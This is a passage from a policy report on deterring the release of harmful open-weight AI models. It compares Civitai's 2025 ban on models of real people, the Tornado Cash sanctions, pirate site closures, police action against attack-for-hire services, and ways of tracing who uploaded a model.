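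Staged access is the most useful practice to reward, because a releaser can still correct or withhold a model that only a few people have. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and The Gradient points out that Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for GPT-4chan, as he did for the records of his bots' conversations. Oakden-Rayner suggested copying medical databases, which require applicants to describe their research and sign an agreement. One also requires them to pass an ethics course first. Özcan and colleagues would similarly widen access to advanced models only after developers show that they can control the risks. A student with no staff to vet applicants would need a host or university to run such a scheme.

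The GPT-4chan case suggests that the ease of limiting access also matters. Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before the release, but its gating feature was not ready. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait. Hugging Face finished the feature within days of the controversy. If it had been ready earlier, Kilcher could have limited access before the first 1,400 downloads with almost no effort.

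Conferences could give awards for well-tested releases, and universities could count such releases towards promotion. Chae and colleagues suggest leaderboards that include safety as well as performance. These rewards would appeal most to academics and to hobbyists who hope for a job in the field. They offer little to someone who wants to publish a model that never refuses, because making it more careful would defeat that purpose.

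## Whether closing an outlet reduces use or only moves it

If rewards and reputation fail to restrain releasers, a government can still try to close the outlets where they distribute their models. Supporters of acting through hosts and payment firms expect each closure to reduce the number of people using harmful models. Critics expect displacement, with users finding the same files elsewhere.

### What to measure

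Critics and supporters of closures often judge them by different measures. Critics look at whether a copy is still online somewhere. Once thousands of people have downloaded a file, a copy nearly always is, so almost every closure fails by this measure. Supporters care more about how easily people can find the file and how many still use it. A model that used to appear in a search on a popular website might now take an evening to find, and some people won't bother. Harm matters most but is the hardest to observe, because victims may not know that an image of them exists, let alone which model produced it.

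Suppose a host removes a model that people downloaded 1,000 times a month, and downloads elsewhere then rise by 700. Displacement is 70%, and the closure prevents 300 downloads a month. Now suppose ten of the 1,000 downloaders wanted the model for abuse. The closure stopped about three of them if they gave up as readily as everyone else, but it may have stopped none if they were the most determined.

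### The Civitai ban on models of real people

The largest known closure involving model files was at Civitai in 2025. Until then, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Civitai's policy on real people focused on content visible on the site, such as example images, and did not explicitly prohibit models that depicted identifiable people without their consent. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, were adapters that reproduced a real person's likeness.

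Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and banned all AI models of real people in May. It cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the production of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily". Its *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a second host, also under pressure from payment firms, restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities.

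Early in May, when Civitai indicated that payment firms were forcing it to change its rules, volunteers began organising on Discord to save its models of real people. Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted anything, and the volunteers acted before the deletions. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models, mostly of female celebrities, to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, and built a separate website that matched each deleted model to its copy.

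Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to a list that University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic gave 404 Media. The copies on Hugging Face therefore amounted to at most a tenth of what Civitai removed. More copies must have survived on private drives and other websites. Even a tenth of the models could satisfy most of the demand if the volunteers saved the popular ones first.

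Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the copies. It removed some celebrity models after Transformer sent it a list of links, but there is no public count of how many of the 5,000 it eventually took down.

The generic names hid the copies from people browsing the site, but Hugging Face could still have detected exact copies by their hashes, which do not change when a file is renamed. Most of the copies were probably exact, because the volunteers were trying to preserve the originals. Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hash of each deleted model. If Civitai had shared its hashes when it announced the ban, Hugging Face could have checked each upload against them.

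### The copies a year later

Many archived models were still online a year after the ban. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosts for image models advertised for purposes that the hosts' rules prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 in data up to May 2026, counting versions and copies separately. Three-quarters were for sexual content, and many others copied copyrighted characters. About 12% had been banned from their original host but were still accessible through an archive that links to copies elsewhere.

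Hugging Face stored many of those copies. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 repositories on the site, which belonged to only 424 accounts. The company could remove much of this material by reviewing those accounts, but deleting everything in them may also remove many harmless files. Two of the repositories each held the same 9,982 files, of which the researchers had identified 365 as harmful, though their keyword search will have missed some harmful models.

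Committed users rely on archives much more heavily. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studies a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images of particular individuals. It found links to 1,451 sexual models, nearly all of them on a single archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but remained downloadable. This is far above Wang and colleagues' 12% because Cui and colleagues looked only at models these users chose to share, while most models in Wang and colleagues' wider survey had never faced a ban.

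However, an archive can grow without uploaders moving to it. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules, the archive in Wang and colleagues' study added a large batch of Civitai models. They call this a migration, but most uploaders seem to have stayed on Civitai while someone else copied their work. The archive only collects models from other hosts, and the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These totals are also weak evidence about the effect of the May ban on models of real people, which made up only 4% of the sample.

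### What nobody measured at Civitai

No study has measured how many people used models of real people before and after the ban. A researcher would need monthly downloads from Civitai, Hugging Face and the archives for both periods. They would also need a comparison group that the ban did not affect, such as adapters for fictional characters, to separate the ban's effect from general growth in AI use. The download figures that Wang and colleagues collected are running totals, which don't show when the downloads took place. Models on the archive averaged about 23,000 downloads and those on Civitai about 1,500, but this could be because archivists preferred popular models.

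Download counts would also not show changes in method. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual images and videos on the 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026, and 56% depicted people who were not celebrities. Training an adapter on someone's likeness takes about 20 photographs, which are easy to find for an actress. Newer tools can animate a single photograph, so someone who wants to humiliate a classmate doesn't need an adapter from Civitai.

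The ban was therefore more likely to protect celebrities than private individuals. The continued activity on 4chan doesn't prove that the ban failed to protect celebrities, because nobody made a comparable count before May 2025 and there might have been more such images without the ban.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Better data exist for Tornado Cash, open-source software that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. It runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can see every payment. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address. The more people use the pool, the more privacy each has. If 1,000 people have each made one deposit, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal. The developers made the programs unalterable in 2020, so not even they could switch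 them off.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash and prohibited Americans from dealing with it, saying that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, compares activity before and after the announcement, using Ethereum records from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72%. The number of new addresses using the service also fell and stayed low.

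After an initial rush of withdrawals, though, the money held in the pools recovered. In every pool except the one for 100-ether deposits, which held most of the money, the average balance was higher than before the sanctions. Balances can grow while traffic falls if the remaining users leave their money in for longer. The comparison somewhat overstates the recovery because the earlier average includes 2020, when the service was new, but Brownworth and colleagues also found balances near or above their previous peaks. Tornado Cash therefore remained useful to the people who kept using it.

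Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) extended the analysis to three blockchains and to June 2025 in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. They report that activity fell by more than 90% on each within a month. Their abstract states that activity "partially recovered" after the Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, but their detailed results show no noticeable rebound on any of the three. Their data end only three months after the sanctions were lifted, so they could not have detected a slow recovery.

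The two studies differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools, which once held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Their own transaction table suggests otherwise, since total deposits minus total withdrawals leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, roughly a quarter below 200,000. Their figure of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions is also too high to be an average. It would imply over 500,000 deposits by August 2022, but their table lists about 202,000 for the whole period. The New York Fed's 72% is therefore the safer estimate of the drop in traffic, and its finding that balances recovered is more plausible.

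Neither study could measure how much use moved elsewhere, because both tracked only the official Tornado Cash programs. A person who switched to a copy of the software, a rival service or a private exchange would appear to have stopped hiding money. The sanctions clearly reduced the use of Tornado Cash, but they may have reduced money laundering by much less.

### Why people stopped using software that still ran

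Most people had used Tornado Cash through websites, and the main ones went offline after the sanctions. Some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers involving its addresses, and major wallets (the apps people use to manage cryptocurrency) disabled access or displayed warnings. Skilled users could still operate the programs directly, but the service had become inconvenient and legally risky for everyone else.

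GitHub also removed the project's source code for a time. EFF, a digital rights group, said this essentially halted further work on it. The removal did not affect the copy running on Ethereum. The Treasury later said it had not meant to stop people from discussing the code, teaching it or including it in publications. In August 2023, a federal district court upheld the sanctions but confirmed that they restricted transactions, not study of the code.

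On Ethereum, specialist firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks before the network records them. Brownworth and colleagues found that several large builders began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions after the court sided with the Treasury. Two builders then accounted for more than half of the blocks that still included them. Although the network was designed to resist censorship, it had come to depend on a few firms, whose willingness to include these transactions depended partly on whether they thought the government was acting lawfully.

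In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had no power to block programs that nobody can own or alter under the statute it had used, because such programs are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later, after they had suppressed use for two and a half years. Prosecutors had separately charged two of the developers.

### Closing pirate film sites

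Economists have studied pirate film sites more closely than any model host, often by tracking the same people's browsing before and after a closure. Their studies cover four countries' worth of enforcement:

- Megaupload was a file-storage site that carried 4% of the world's internet traffic until US authorities closed it in January 2012. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. In December 2011 the share of internet users who visited Megaupload or its sister site ranged from just under 2% in the United States to 17% in Spain. If the closure made people pay for films, revenue should have risen most where the site had been most popular, and it did.
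- Germany's kino.to did not store films but linked to copies elsewhere. Police raided it in June 2011. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, followed 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 in each of three comparison countries.
- British courts ordered internet providers to block one pirate site in 2012, 19 more in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with those who had used them little or not at all.
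- MegafilmesHD was Brazil's most visited pirate site when police closed it in November 2015. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, used the same method to study 2,557 people.

| Action | Use of other pirate sites | Legal viewing | Time observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaupload closed, 2012 | Not measured | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% | 18 weeks |
| kino.to closed, 2011 | Up among its former users | No clear change | About 6 months |
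| One site blocked in Britain, 2012 | Up | No lasting change | 3 months |
| 19 sites blocked in Britain, 2013 | Down at file-storage sites, but not at torrent sites | Up 8% | 3 months |
| 53 sites blocked in Britain, 2014 | Down | Up 7–12% | 3 months |
| MegafilmesHD closed, 2015 | Similar sites up 20% | Netflix visits up 6% | 3 months |

Kino.to had 79% of its market, so if none of its users had switched, their visits to pirate sites would have fallen by at least 79%. They fell by 27%, so a rough estimate is that about two-thirds of the lost visits moved to other sites. Six months later, the second-largest site and a newcomer each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest, which would make another closure less effective. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, an earlier version of the study by Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, called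 the decline "significant but short-lived".

Publicity about the closure of kino.to increased piracy among people who had never used the site. Those who read news about the closure visited pirate sites about 35% more, mainly after articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers would face no legal consequences. Partly for this reason, piracy across the whole German sample fell by only 4.5%. Cui and colleagues withheld the name of the archive they studied to avoid sending it more visitors.

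The British results suggest that authorities should act against many outlets at once. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but losing 19 may mean having to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk downloading malware, which makes a paid service more attractive. Smith's earlier paper, *Website Blocking Revisited*, estimated that the 2014 blocks cut total piracy by 22% among affected users. The 2020 paper gives no such estimate, because these users' visits to unblocked pirate sites were already falling slightly before the blocks and the method probably exaggerated the effect.

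The effect also depends on whether an action removes files or only links. Megaupload's closure took 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) offline and broke the links that other sites had to those files. When German police closed kino.to, the films it linked to remained online, and a new site could easily list them again.

None of these studies shows that the effects last. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes research in which blocking led some households away from piracy, while others learned to get around the blocks, and legal viewing did not change significantly. Brett Danaher, the lead author of the British study, accepts that a few months of data cannot rule out a later return to piracy, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. The university programme behind the British and Brazilian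 studies receives gifts from the American film industry's trade association, which has an interest in such enforcement. *The Decline of Online Piracy* (Quintais and Poort, 2019) attributes reductions in copyright infringement to markets rather than enforcement.

### How far these cases apply to model weights

Sanctions like those on Tornado Cash would probably reduce use of an open-weight model less than they reduced use of the mixer. A mixer hides each user among the others, so when some leave, the rest become easier to identify and have a reason to leave too. A downloaded model runs just as well after other people stop using it, though its remaining users may miss the advice and new adapters that a large community produces.

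A film pirate also has to keep coming back for new films, whereas a person needs to download a model only once. Suppose 10,000 people already have a model and another 1,000 would download it each month. If closing the main outlet deters 27% of newcomers, the same proportion by which piracy fell among kino.to's users, 18,760 people will have the model after a year instead of 22,000, a reduction of about 15%. If the host had removed the model before anyone downloaded it, the reduction would have been 27%.

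People come back for newer models, which helps enforcement. An adapter usually works only with the base model it was trained for or a closely related one, so an archive of old adapters becomes less useful as users move to better base models. Closing an outlet may reduce the supply of new adapters if uploaders lose the audience that made their work worthwhile, even though it may do little about existing files. The Civitai data don't show whether this happened, because Wang and colleagues did not report new uploads of real people's likenesses separately.

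Closing outlets should also work better for the largest models than for adapters, because larger files are harder to host elsewhere. Replacing Megaupload's 25 petabytes would have been a huge task. If an adapter takes up 200 megabytes, the 5,000 models that volunteers copied from Civitai would fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A single copy of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, as much as 14,000 such adapters, and few volunteers could afford to distribute it to thousands of people. File-sharing networks reduce this difference, because downloaders supply the storage and bandwidth.

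Enforcement against film piracy also benefited from legal alternatives. A blocked viewer could subscribe to Netflix, though in Brazil students and the unemployed were the least likely to turn to paid streaming. Someone who downloaded a model with its safeguards removed because the original refused harmless medical questions might accept an ordinary model that answers them. No lawful service offers sexual images of people who haven't consented, so someone who wants them must keep looking or give up.

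Civitai announced its ban before deleting the models, which gave volunteers time to copy them, whereas Megaupload's users had no warning. A host can avoid giving advance warning by disabling downloads first and hearing the uploader's objections afterwards, restoring the file if it made a mistake. It can also share hashes with other hosts so that they all remove exact copies on the same day. The British blocks suggest that simultaneous removals would deter more people than a series of separate ones, although nobody has tested this on model files.

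The value of a partial reduction depends on the harm. Many people who make sexual images of classmates or celebrities are probably casual users, so a closure that discourages a quarter of them could spare many victims. A terrorist looking for help with a biological weapon is unlikely to give up because a file has moved, and a single success could kill thousands. Closing outlets after a model that dangerous has been published is too late, even if it reduces downloads by 90%.

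## Whether punishing individuals deters others, and whether they can be found

Prosecuting a releaser may discourage others from publishing models, if they hear about the case and believe that the police could find them too. It can't retrieve a model that has already been published, and neither can closing the model's host. The closest precedents are prosecutions of people who wrote software for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency.

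### The developers of Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet

On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the three founders of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed business that transmitted criminal proceeds. The offence carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Prosecutors plan to retry him from 26 April 2027 on both charges, which carry up to 40 years, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

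Even the one conviction may not last. In September 2025 Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him despite the verdict. She was due to hear arguments in April 2026 and had not ruled when she set the retrial date on 25 August. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an update from the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports cryptocurrency developers, quotes her as saying that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play".

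According to the law firm Mayer Brown, neither side disputed that Storm had laundered nothing himself, that he learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, or that other people used it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the crimes. In its announcement of the verdict, *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York stressed that the founders paid for the service's infrastructure, promoted it and took out more than $12 million in profits. They also kept it running after the FBI publicly blamed North Korean hackers for a theft whose proceeds were passing through it. Storm's lawyers replied that he had built a neutral tool he could not control, and that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. In April 2026 they pointed the judge to a new Supreme Court ruling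 that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for its customers' music piracy.

The founders of Samourai Wallet, another mixer, had a much weaker defence because they had looked for criminal customers. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) reports that William Lonergan Hill recommended the service on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to clean "dirty BTC". His co-founder, Keonne Rodriguez, publicly invited people who had hacked a social media platform to send their proceeds through it. In November 2025 a federal judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four, and fined each of them $250,000. She also ordered them to forfeit $237.8 million, the full amount of criminal money traced to the service. They settled that order by paying $6.4 million, the fees Samourai had earned, which was less than 3% of the amount ordered.

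A Dutch court took a broader view of responsibility in May 2024, when it sentenced Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, to 64 months in prison for laundering $1.2 billion. The court found that he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the money came from crime, according to the translation quoted in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. That standard requires no agreement with the criminals. Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* that the court treated the code as the launderer and then blamed its author. She adds that he could be answerable forever for other people's use of the programs, because nobody can alter them. Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. In mid-2026 the court had not set a hearing date, and his supporters hoped for one in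 2027.

### What a person who only publishes weights has in common with them

A hobbyist who uploads a model and does nothing more with it runs no service, collects no fees and never hears from most of its users. American prosecutors would therefore lack most of the evidence they used against Storm and the Samourai founders. They would also need a different law, because publishing model weights does not transmit money.

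Some releasers do more than upload files. One who advertises a model to fraudsters resembles Hill and Rodriguez. One who learns of abuse but still runs a hosted version, takes donations and answers users' questions is closer to Storm's position. The Dutch reasoning could cover more releasers, since anyone whose model has thousands of downloads accepts a significant chance that someone will misuse it. But laundering money is already a crime, whereas publishing a general-purpose model usually isn't, so a court would first need an offence to apply that reasoning to. Britain's new offences provide one for certain image generators, and they don't require the releaser to run a service or make a profit.

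These cases are poor evidence of deterrence, because nobody knows how many developers dropped similar projects after hearing about them. Mayer Brown thought the Storm verdict might slightly slow the development of mixers. Developers have also had reason to think prosecution is unlikely. In April 2025 the US Justice Department announced that its prosecutors would stop charging regulatory violations involving digital assets, including unlicensed money transmitting. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Mixer Co-Founder Gets Four Years in Money-Laundering Case* (2025) calls the Samourai case "one of the rare cryptocurrency prosecutions under the Trump administration". The third founder of Tornado Cash, Roman Semenov, faces similar charges but is still at large.

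Storm's supporters had raised $4.7 million for his defence by the time of the verdict, and the Ethereum Foundation pledged $500,000 towards his appeal. A hobbyist with EUR 20,000 could never pay for a four-week trial, but donors like these would remove much of the financial threat. They might also make a prosecuted releaser more admired than before. Prison remains the more credible threat to someone with a sympathetic community, because donors can't serve the sentence for them.

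### Lawsuits against people who shared music

After pursuing the companies behind file-sharing networks, the American record industry began suing individuals on a large scale in 2003. It demanded the names of about 1,600 users from internet providers and filed its first 261 lawsuits against people who shared songs. The main aim was to deter the public rather than to stop those particular people, according to *Lesson Spurned?*, a study of how music pirates reacted. If only a million Americans were sharing music then, the first lawsuits targeted about one in 3,800 of them. The industry relied on publicity to make the risk feel larger than it was.

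In *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) tracked the file-sharing of more than 2,000 people while the music industry threatened and filed lawsuits. Sharing fell, and people who shared many files reacted differently from those who shared few, but the researchers still found a substantial amount of music on the networks afterwards.

Both results can be true because a song remains available as long as one person still offers it. Suppose a threat persuades 90% of sharers to stop, and each decides independently. If three people offer a rare recording, the chance that all three stop is 0.9^3, or about 73%. If 50 people offer a popular song, the chance that all 50 stop is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The same threat could therefore eliminate an obscure model adapter with one or two uploaders and leave a popular model as easy to find as before.

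The comparison with releasers is imperfect because the record companies had money and a direct interest in suing, whereas the victims of a misused model are scattered and often poor. The companies could also find people to sue, because file-sharing networks reveal each user's internet address to other users. When someone uploads a model to a website, only the host sees their address.

### Police action against attack-for-hire services

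Better data exist on services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers pay about $10 to $20 a month, often to disconnect opponents from online games. Many operators are in their late teens or early twenties and started as customers. A few have earned hundreds of thousands of dollars, but most earn very little, so they resemble hobbyist releasers more than the founders of Tornado Cash did.

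Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured how police action affected the number of attacks. Attackers often bounce traffic off badly configured computers to amplify it. The researchers used records from decoy machines that pose as such computers and log each attack, and checked them against the running totals that the services publish to impress customers. They then estimated how many attacks to expect each week:

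log(expected attacks) = starting level + trend + time of year + effect of police action

The last term applies only in the weeks after an event. For the FBI's December 2018 operation, it was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, there were roughly 32% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season.

The table also includes results from *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), which used similar methods to study two later rounds of seizures.

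| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its section for attack services, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man linked to the service vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the largest service, Webstresser, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| American court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
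| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 addresses and arrest seven people, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect, although sentences look effective in the table. Other events that month may explain part of the fall after the Mirai sentence. No significant fall followed when a British court sentenced the operator of another service to 24 months in April 2017, a harsher penalty than the suspended sentence in the vDOS case. They also looked for unexplained falls first and then matched them to events in the news, which makes coincidental matches more likely. Their result fits the wider finding that the severity of punishment matters less for deterrence than its certainty.

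Enforcement probably also provoked revenge attacks. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks.

The December 2022 seizures were the largest and took down about half the services then operating, but their effect was brief. Attacks usually dip around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat the 20% to 40% fall as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved. More than half of the seized services came back, typically within a day, and the two that reported over half of all attacks survived both rounds of seizures.

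The operators' behaviour is more encouraging. Of the 48 services seized in the first round, 23 never returned. If each of the seven arrests accounts for one of these, the other 16 closed without an arrest. Two operators openly gave up and tried to sell their code or find legitimate work, and the others left quietly. The services that did return attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. On hacking forums, users who had mocked the skills of British police five years earlier now discussed the risk of arrest. Police action seems to have led some operators to quit permanently, even though others soon met the demand.

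An attack service has to stay online to be useful, so its operator risks arrest every day and can quit at any time. A model releaser takes most of the risk at the moment of upload, so the threat of punishment has to deter them before their first offence, when they know least about the law.

### Warning people before they act

The most promising result in these studies came from advertising. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency used Google advertisements to tell young people in the UK who searched for attack services that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

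Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, scaling both to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend lines had slopes of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, only in Britain, the British slope fell to −0.1 and the American one rose to 6.8. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the two countries share a language and many of the same forums. But attacks on British targets started growing again within months of the campaign's end, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe have had mixed results.

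Collier and colleagues think the advertising campaign mainly kept newcomers out. They doubt that it changed anyone's estimate of the risk of prison, and think it worked by correcting a common belief that buying attacks was harmless and practically legal. *Lesson Spurned?* likewise reports that most people who downloaded music showed little awareness of doing wrong.

A model host could copy the idea cheaply. If someone in Britain starts to upload an adapter whose description suggests sexual images of real people, the host could display the relevant offence and its maximum sentence before accepting the file. Some hobbyists have probably never heard of the law and would stop there. The warning would not affect people who already know they are breaking the law. The host also couldn't use it against someone who lawfully publishes a text model without safeguards, because there would be no offence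 to cite.

British police also set up fake attack services before the seizures of December 2022. When visitors registered, the sites warned them that they had contacted the police. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months but were mostly inactive after about the first week. Similar decoys could make people more wary of downloading abusive models, but they would do less to deter uploaders, who don't need to trust a stranger's website in the same way.

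### Tracing an upload to a person

A host normally holds an email address for each account and a log of the internet addresses that used it. Police can ask a court to make the host hand these over, then ask the internet provider who was using a logged internet address at the time. One record often leads to another. Vu and colleagues mention an operator who was arrested in 2018 after investigators started with his account at Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, and linked it to his Google account.

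Investigators can't trace an uploader through company records if the uploader used a throwaway email address and a service that hides their internet address, or if one of the companies has deleted its logs or is in a country that won't cooperate. It's easier to stay hidden with a small file. If an anonymity network carries one megabyte a second, a 200-megabyte adapter uploads in under four minutes, whereas the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take 32 days.

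Payment records last longer than connection logs, especially on a public blockchain. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a cryptocurrency mixer, and accepted the forensic evidence linking him to it. Investigators also used a payment to find the server of Hansa, an illegal online market, after it had moved from the Netherlands to Lithuania. The payment came from a Bitcoin address that appeared in the old server's logs.

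Someone who gives a model away receives no payments from its users, so there may be no payment records from users to identify them. There may still be a bill for the rented machine that trained the model, or a donation page under the same pseudonym. The journalist who identified the maker of WormGPT didn't need payment records, because the man had reused old nicknames.

Police have found people who sell or buy AI-generated abuse images. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in Operation Cumberland, which began with a Danish man who had made such images and distributed them through his own website, where users paid a token sum online for a password. The operation concerned images, which were already illegal in many countries, so it is only indirect evidence about how easily police could find the people who publish the models.

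### What fingerprints and watermarks identify

Investigators can also examine the model itself for a fingerprint, which is a pattern in its weights or in its answers to certain questions that shows which model it was derived from. Modifying a model usually changes most of its weights only slightly, so a program can tell that two models are closely related by comparing their weights one by one. Models that different teams trained from scratch show almost no such similarity.

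Fingerprints could help with some of the earlier problems. A host could use them to tell that an unlabelled upload is a stripped copy of a very capable base model. If police had seized the fraudster's computer, the pensioner who sued the student could use them to show that the model on it descended from the student's version.

Identifying the model a copy came from doesn't reveal who uploaded the copy. If 40,000 people downloaded the parent model, any of them could have made the new copy, and so could anyone they passed it to. A fingerprint identifies the original developer with some confidence, but that developer is usually already known and may have done nothing wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for a harm. Their proposed safeguards include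 tracing methods, mainly for studying how models spread and what people use them for.

A watermark is a pattern that someone adds on purpose, either to a model's weights to show who made the model or to its output to show that a machine produced the text or picture. Tse and colleagues warn that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove or bypass its built-in labels, so malicious users can produce material with no detectable signature. They add that a developer who has released weights can no longer trace a particular misuse to its source.

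Watermarks can identify a person only when a developer gives private copies to a few recipients and marks each copy differently. Ten marks, each either present or absent, are enough to distinguish 1,024 recipients. If a copy leaks, the developer can look up who received it. This doesn't work for a public release, because everyone downloads the same file.

### The leak of a Mistral model

In January 2024, for example, an anonymous user uploaded a capable language model to Hugging Face without saying where it came from. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its own service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the company had trained it. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked.

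Users had worked out the model's likely origin from its behaviour but could not tell who had uploaded it. Mistral could trace the leak to a customer because it had given early copies to a limited number of them. Mensch did not say whether the watermark differed for each customer or the company found the source another way. He did not publicly name the employee and responded with good humour, suggesting on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

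The leaker was an employee with a job and a contract to lose, so a company that wanted to punish them as a warning to others probably could have. A hobbyist who modifies a public model has signed no such contract. The case is mainly relevant to staged release, where marking each early copy gives recipients a reason to keep it private.

### Which releasers a prosecution could deter

University groups and established nonprofits are the easiest to deter, because they publish under their own names and have much to lose. A single conversation can be enough. The closure of the hacking forum's section in 2016, which had the longest effect in the table, followed a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent, without any court punishment. Because these groups are so responsive, the greater danger is that a vague law also scares them away from useful releases.

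Hobbyists whose names are known are harder to predict. Those who don't realise a release is illegal may respond to a warning, and those who release models only for the attention may stop after a well-publicised arrest of someone like them. But committed believers in openness may see a prosecution as proof that they are right, particularly if donors would pay for their defence.

Anonymous uploaders are more likely to be identified the more often they publish. Suppose each upload carries a 2% chance of a mistake that reveals who they are, such as connecting once without hiding their internet address. The chance of at least one such mistake over n uploads is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 45% for 30 uploads and 87% for 100. Patient police can therefore expect to find many of the most prolific uploaders, and arresting them would reduce the supply of new models.

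People who upload repeatedly are easier to catch but not necessarily easier to deter, because each new upload still adds only about 2% to their chance of being caught. A court can strengthen the threat by basing the sentence on the whole series, so that someone making a thirtieth upload also risks punishment for the previous 29.

Police and prosecutors have almost no chance of catching and convicting a careful person who uploads one model and never returns. This matters most when the model is very dangerous, because one release is enough to do serious harm.

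Fear of punishment can even cause a release. In September 2016 one of the creators of Mirai, malware that took over household devices and used them for attacks, published its source code on a hacking forum. Collier and colleagues report that he apparently feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later an attack using Mirai disrupted Twitter, Netflix and Reddit. Someone who privately holds an illegal model could reason the same way, since possession looks less suspicious once thousands of people have the file. Prosecutors could reduce this incentive by being more lenient with people who hand over or delete a model before anyone else has it, and by treating publication as much more serious than possession.

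## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

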